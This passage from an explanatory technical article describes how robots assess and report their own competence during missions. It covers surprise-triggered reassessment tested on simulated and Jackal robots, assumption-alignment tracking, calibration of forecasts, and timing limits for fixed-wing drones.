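Conlon and colleagues tested seven limits (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1) in a simulated 4 by 10 m room. The robot had to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving time. On the way it met a patch of ground that slowed it down and disturbed its steering, then a wall across its path. Its world model included each of these only once the robot had sensed it. Each assessment used 10 rollouts, and the robot checked its position against the predictions once a second.

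A check took 0.003 seconds on average and a reassessment took 46.17 seconds. Reassessing at every check during a 60-second drive would take about 46 minutes of computing. With a limit of 0, the robot made an assessment only before the start, while a limit of 1 made it reassess almost continuously. Over 140 runs, higher limits correlated with smaller errors in the score (−0.75) and more computing time (0.86).

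The researchers found that a limit close to zero gave a good balance. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a Mars rover might need a higher limit to catch unexpected events early, while a food delivery robot might need a lower one to avoid needless delays.

"Error" in this experiment means the difference between the robot's latest score and the score from the same method run continuously. Raising the limit brings the robot's behaviour closer to that reference, so the error was almost certain to fall. The experiment does not compare the scores with how often the robot arrived in time. The reference is also imprecise, because it too uses 10 rollouts. If 7 of 10 succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 35% to 93%.

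A minimum standard deviation of 1 m for every predicted coordinate also made the trigger less sensitive. The researchers set this minimum to keep an overconfident world model from predicting an exact position. With a limit of 0.1, the robot therefore had to be at least 1.6 m from its expected position along one axis to trigger a reassessment.

### Tests with a real ground robot

Conlon and colleagues then sent a small wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, about 4 m across a laboratory. They made 20 runs in each of three conditions, using sandbags as rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle. The table gives the average model quality:

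| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The conditions come in the same order in both columns, but unexpected rough ground lowered the real robot's average much less than the simulated robot's. The same kind of problem on real ground might therefore trigger a limit tuned in simulation late, or not at all.

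The high values in the top row suggest that the world model predicted too much variation. If the predicted spread were right, the index for each quantity would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the lowest index would average at most 0.5. Such a model causes few false alarms but is slow to detect real trouble.

These 60 runs tested only the trigger. The researchers demonstrated the whole cycle in 10 more runs, with a limit of 0.05 and the study's first author as the supervisor. Each time, a box appeared in the robot's path and the robot stopped. The software reassessed the mission and reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered the robot around the box. A second reassessment gave "very good confidence", and the robot drove on to its goal. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but not how an ordinary operator would respond, because the supervisor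 had helped design the system.

The new rollouts are useful only if the world model includes whatever caused the surprise. In the demonstration, the box carried a printed marker that the robot's camera could recognise, so the software could place a copy of the box in the simulator. Without the copy, the simulated robot would have driven through the real box's position. Conlon and colleagues note that some sensors cannot tell a concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size, and suggest that the supervisor could supply such details.

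A well-chosen trigger can also give earlier warning. In their 2023 delivery experiment, Conlon and colleagues monitored the craters and dust visible within ten grid squares of the robot, rather than the robot's position, so it could reassess before it reached a hazard. In a separate test, they removed obstacles partway through some missions, and the score rose. An operator who saw such a rise could continue a mission that had looked doubtful.

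### Monitoring the designers' assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) updates the forecast without running new simulations. Cao, Gautam and colleagues start from the assumptions that designers build into a robot's software (*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*). For example, the designers of a navigation program may assume that the camera images are up to date and that the robot moves straight when told to. For each assumption, the designers write an alignment checker, a small program that tests whether it still holds. They also write progress checkers, which track measures such as average speed and the share of the distance covered.

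The software then finds the moments in past runs when the checkers gave the most similar results. For each of these moments, it knows the ratio η between the time the rest of the run took and the time the planner had expected. The forecast is:

predicted total time = time elapsed + planned remaining time × η

Suppose a robot has driven for 40 seconds and its planner estimates another 50. In the three most similar past moments, η was 1, 1.2 and 2, which gives predicted totals of 90, 100 and 140 seconds. If these moments are weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by similarity, the predicted chance of finishing within 120 seconds is 80%.

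Cao and colleagues tested AAT on a simulated robot driving to its charger, another simulated robot in a grid maze, and a real Sawyer arm arranging nine blocks. In the charger task, runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. In all three tasks, the forecasts separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. The alignment checkers generally did so earlier than the progress checkers.

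The researchers also changed the conditions during some runs:

- **Noisy camera.** After 60 seconds, they added camera noise at a level that the training runs had included. The forecast based on alignment checkers dropped at once. The one based on progress checkers took much longer, because the robot had made a good start.
- **Damaged wheels.** They made the robot drift at least twice as badly as in any training run. The checkers detected the problem, but the software kept predicting success for a long time.
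- **Moving blocks.** For the first minute, a person moved each block as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects did not work properly, so the alignment checkers wrongly indicated success. The progress checkers indicated failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

The case of the damaged wheels is the most worrying for an operator, because the software had detected the fault and still gave a favourable forecast. No past run resembled the situation, so even the most similar ones were misleading. A safer design would withdraw the forecast when the most similar past runs are too different from the current one.

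AAT also takes a lot of preparation. For the charger task, it needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the robot's own decision-making software. It needs records of both failed and successful runs, which are expensive to collect with aircraft. Simulated failures would cost less but would bring back the sim-to-real gap. ET-GOA needs no record of failures, but it needs a simulator and the time to run it.

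### Assessing the forecast itself

Cao and colleagues later designed their second model, which corrects a robot's self-assessments, for use with AAT. It estimates the chance that AAT's forecast of success or failure is correct, based on how closely the current situation resembles past runs, how certain the forecast is, how much of the predicted time has passed, and how much of the task is complete. If AAT forecasts success and the second model gives that forecast a 60% chance of being right, the operator should treat success as 60% likely.

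In the table, the ranking score measures discriminability, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Model | Charger task: ranking | Charger task: calibration error | Block task: ranking | Block task: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAT | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| AAT with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
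| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The ranking scores are not directly comparable because AAT's measures how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, while the second model's measures how well it separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. The second model also had additional training data. When AAT was given the same data, it had a higher ranking score than the second model on the charger task. The improvement in calibration is clearer because, on both tasks, the second model had a much lower calibration error than AAT with the extra data.

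### Which observations should void the statement

The operator should receive the forecast together with a list of observations that would invalidate it. Some events are easy to name in advance. *ROSA* (2025), which describes a system that lets robots adapt during a mission, uses the example of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. A thruster may fail, the water visibility may change, or the battery level may drop suddenly. If the battery level becomes critical, the vehicle abandons the inspection to recharge, and a forecast of the inspection time no longer applies.

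For the survey drone, the list might look like this:

| Observation | Why the forecast no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Wind or temperature outside the simulated range | No rollout covers these conditions |
| Battery level or position with a surprise index below the limit | The world model is no longer predicting this flight well |
| A faulty sensor or motor | The rollouts assumed working hardware |
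| A new route, payload or software version | The rollouts describe a different mission or policy |

Each entry needs a number, such as "wind above 8 m/s for ten seconds" instead of "strong wind", so that the operator doesn't have to guess what counts. It also needs a way to measure that number. A drone without a wind sensor, for example, would have to estimate the wind from its drift.

The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the forecast is right. For example, if the simulator models the wind at the last target incorrectly, no reading will show the error until the drone gets there.

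### Why a fixed-wing aircraft cannot wait

The Jackal could stand still while a laptop ran the new rollouts, and in the main experiments the researchers did not count this time towards the 60-second limit. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and using up its battery while the rollouts run.

In the 2025 aircraft study by Conlon and colleagues, simulating 25 one-minute missions took 46.7 seconds. If an alarm came 15 seconds into such a mission, even simulating only the remaining 45 seconds would take about 35 seconds, leaving the operator 10 seconds to act. In calm air, the simulated drone would use about 28 percentage points of its battery during the wait. A longer mission would have the same problem, because its simulations would take longer too. At the same speed, 25 simulations of an hour's flight would take about 47 minutes.

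Running the rollouts in parallel on more processors would shorten the wait. The new rollouts should also start from where the drone will be when they finish, not from where it was when the alarm sounded. If the drone circles while it waits, the rollouts have to include the battery power this uses.

The analyst can also do some of the work before launch by simulating the rest of the mission from several unfavourable situations, such as reaching the second target with 10 points less battery than expected. During the flight, the software can then look up the closest case. The operator still has to decide in advance what the drone should do when no valid forecast exists. If the rule is to fly home, the analyst should simulate the return from different points on the route, in wind that might trigger the alarm.
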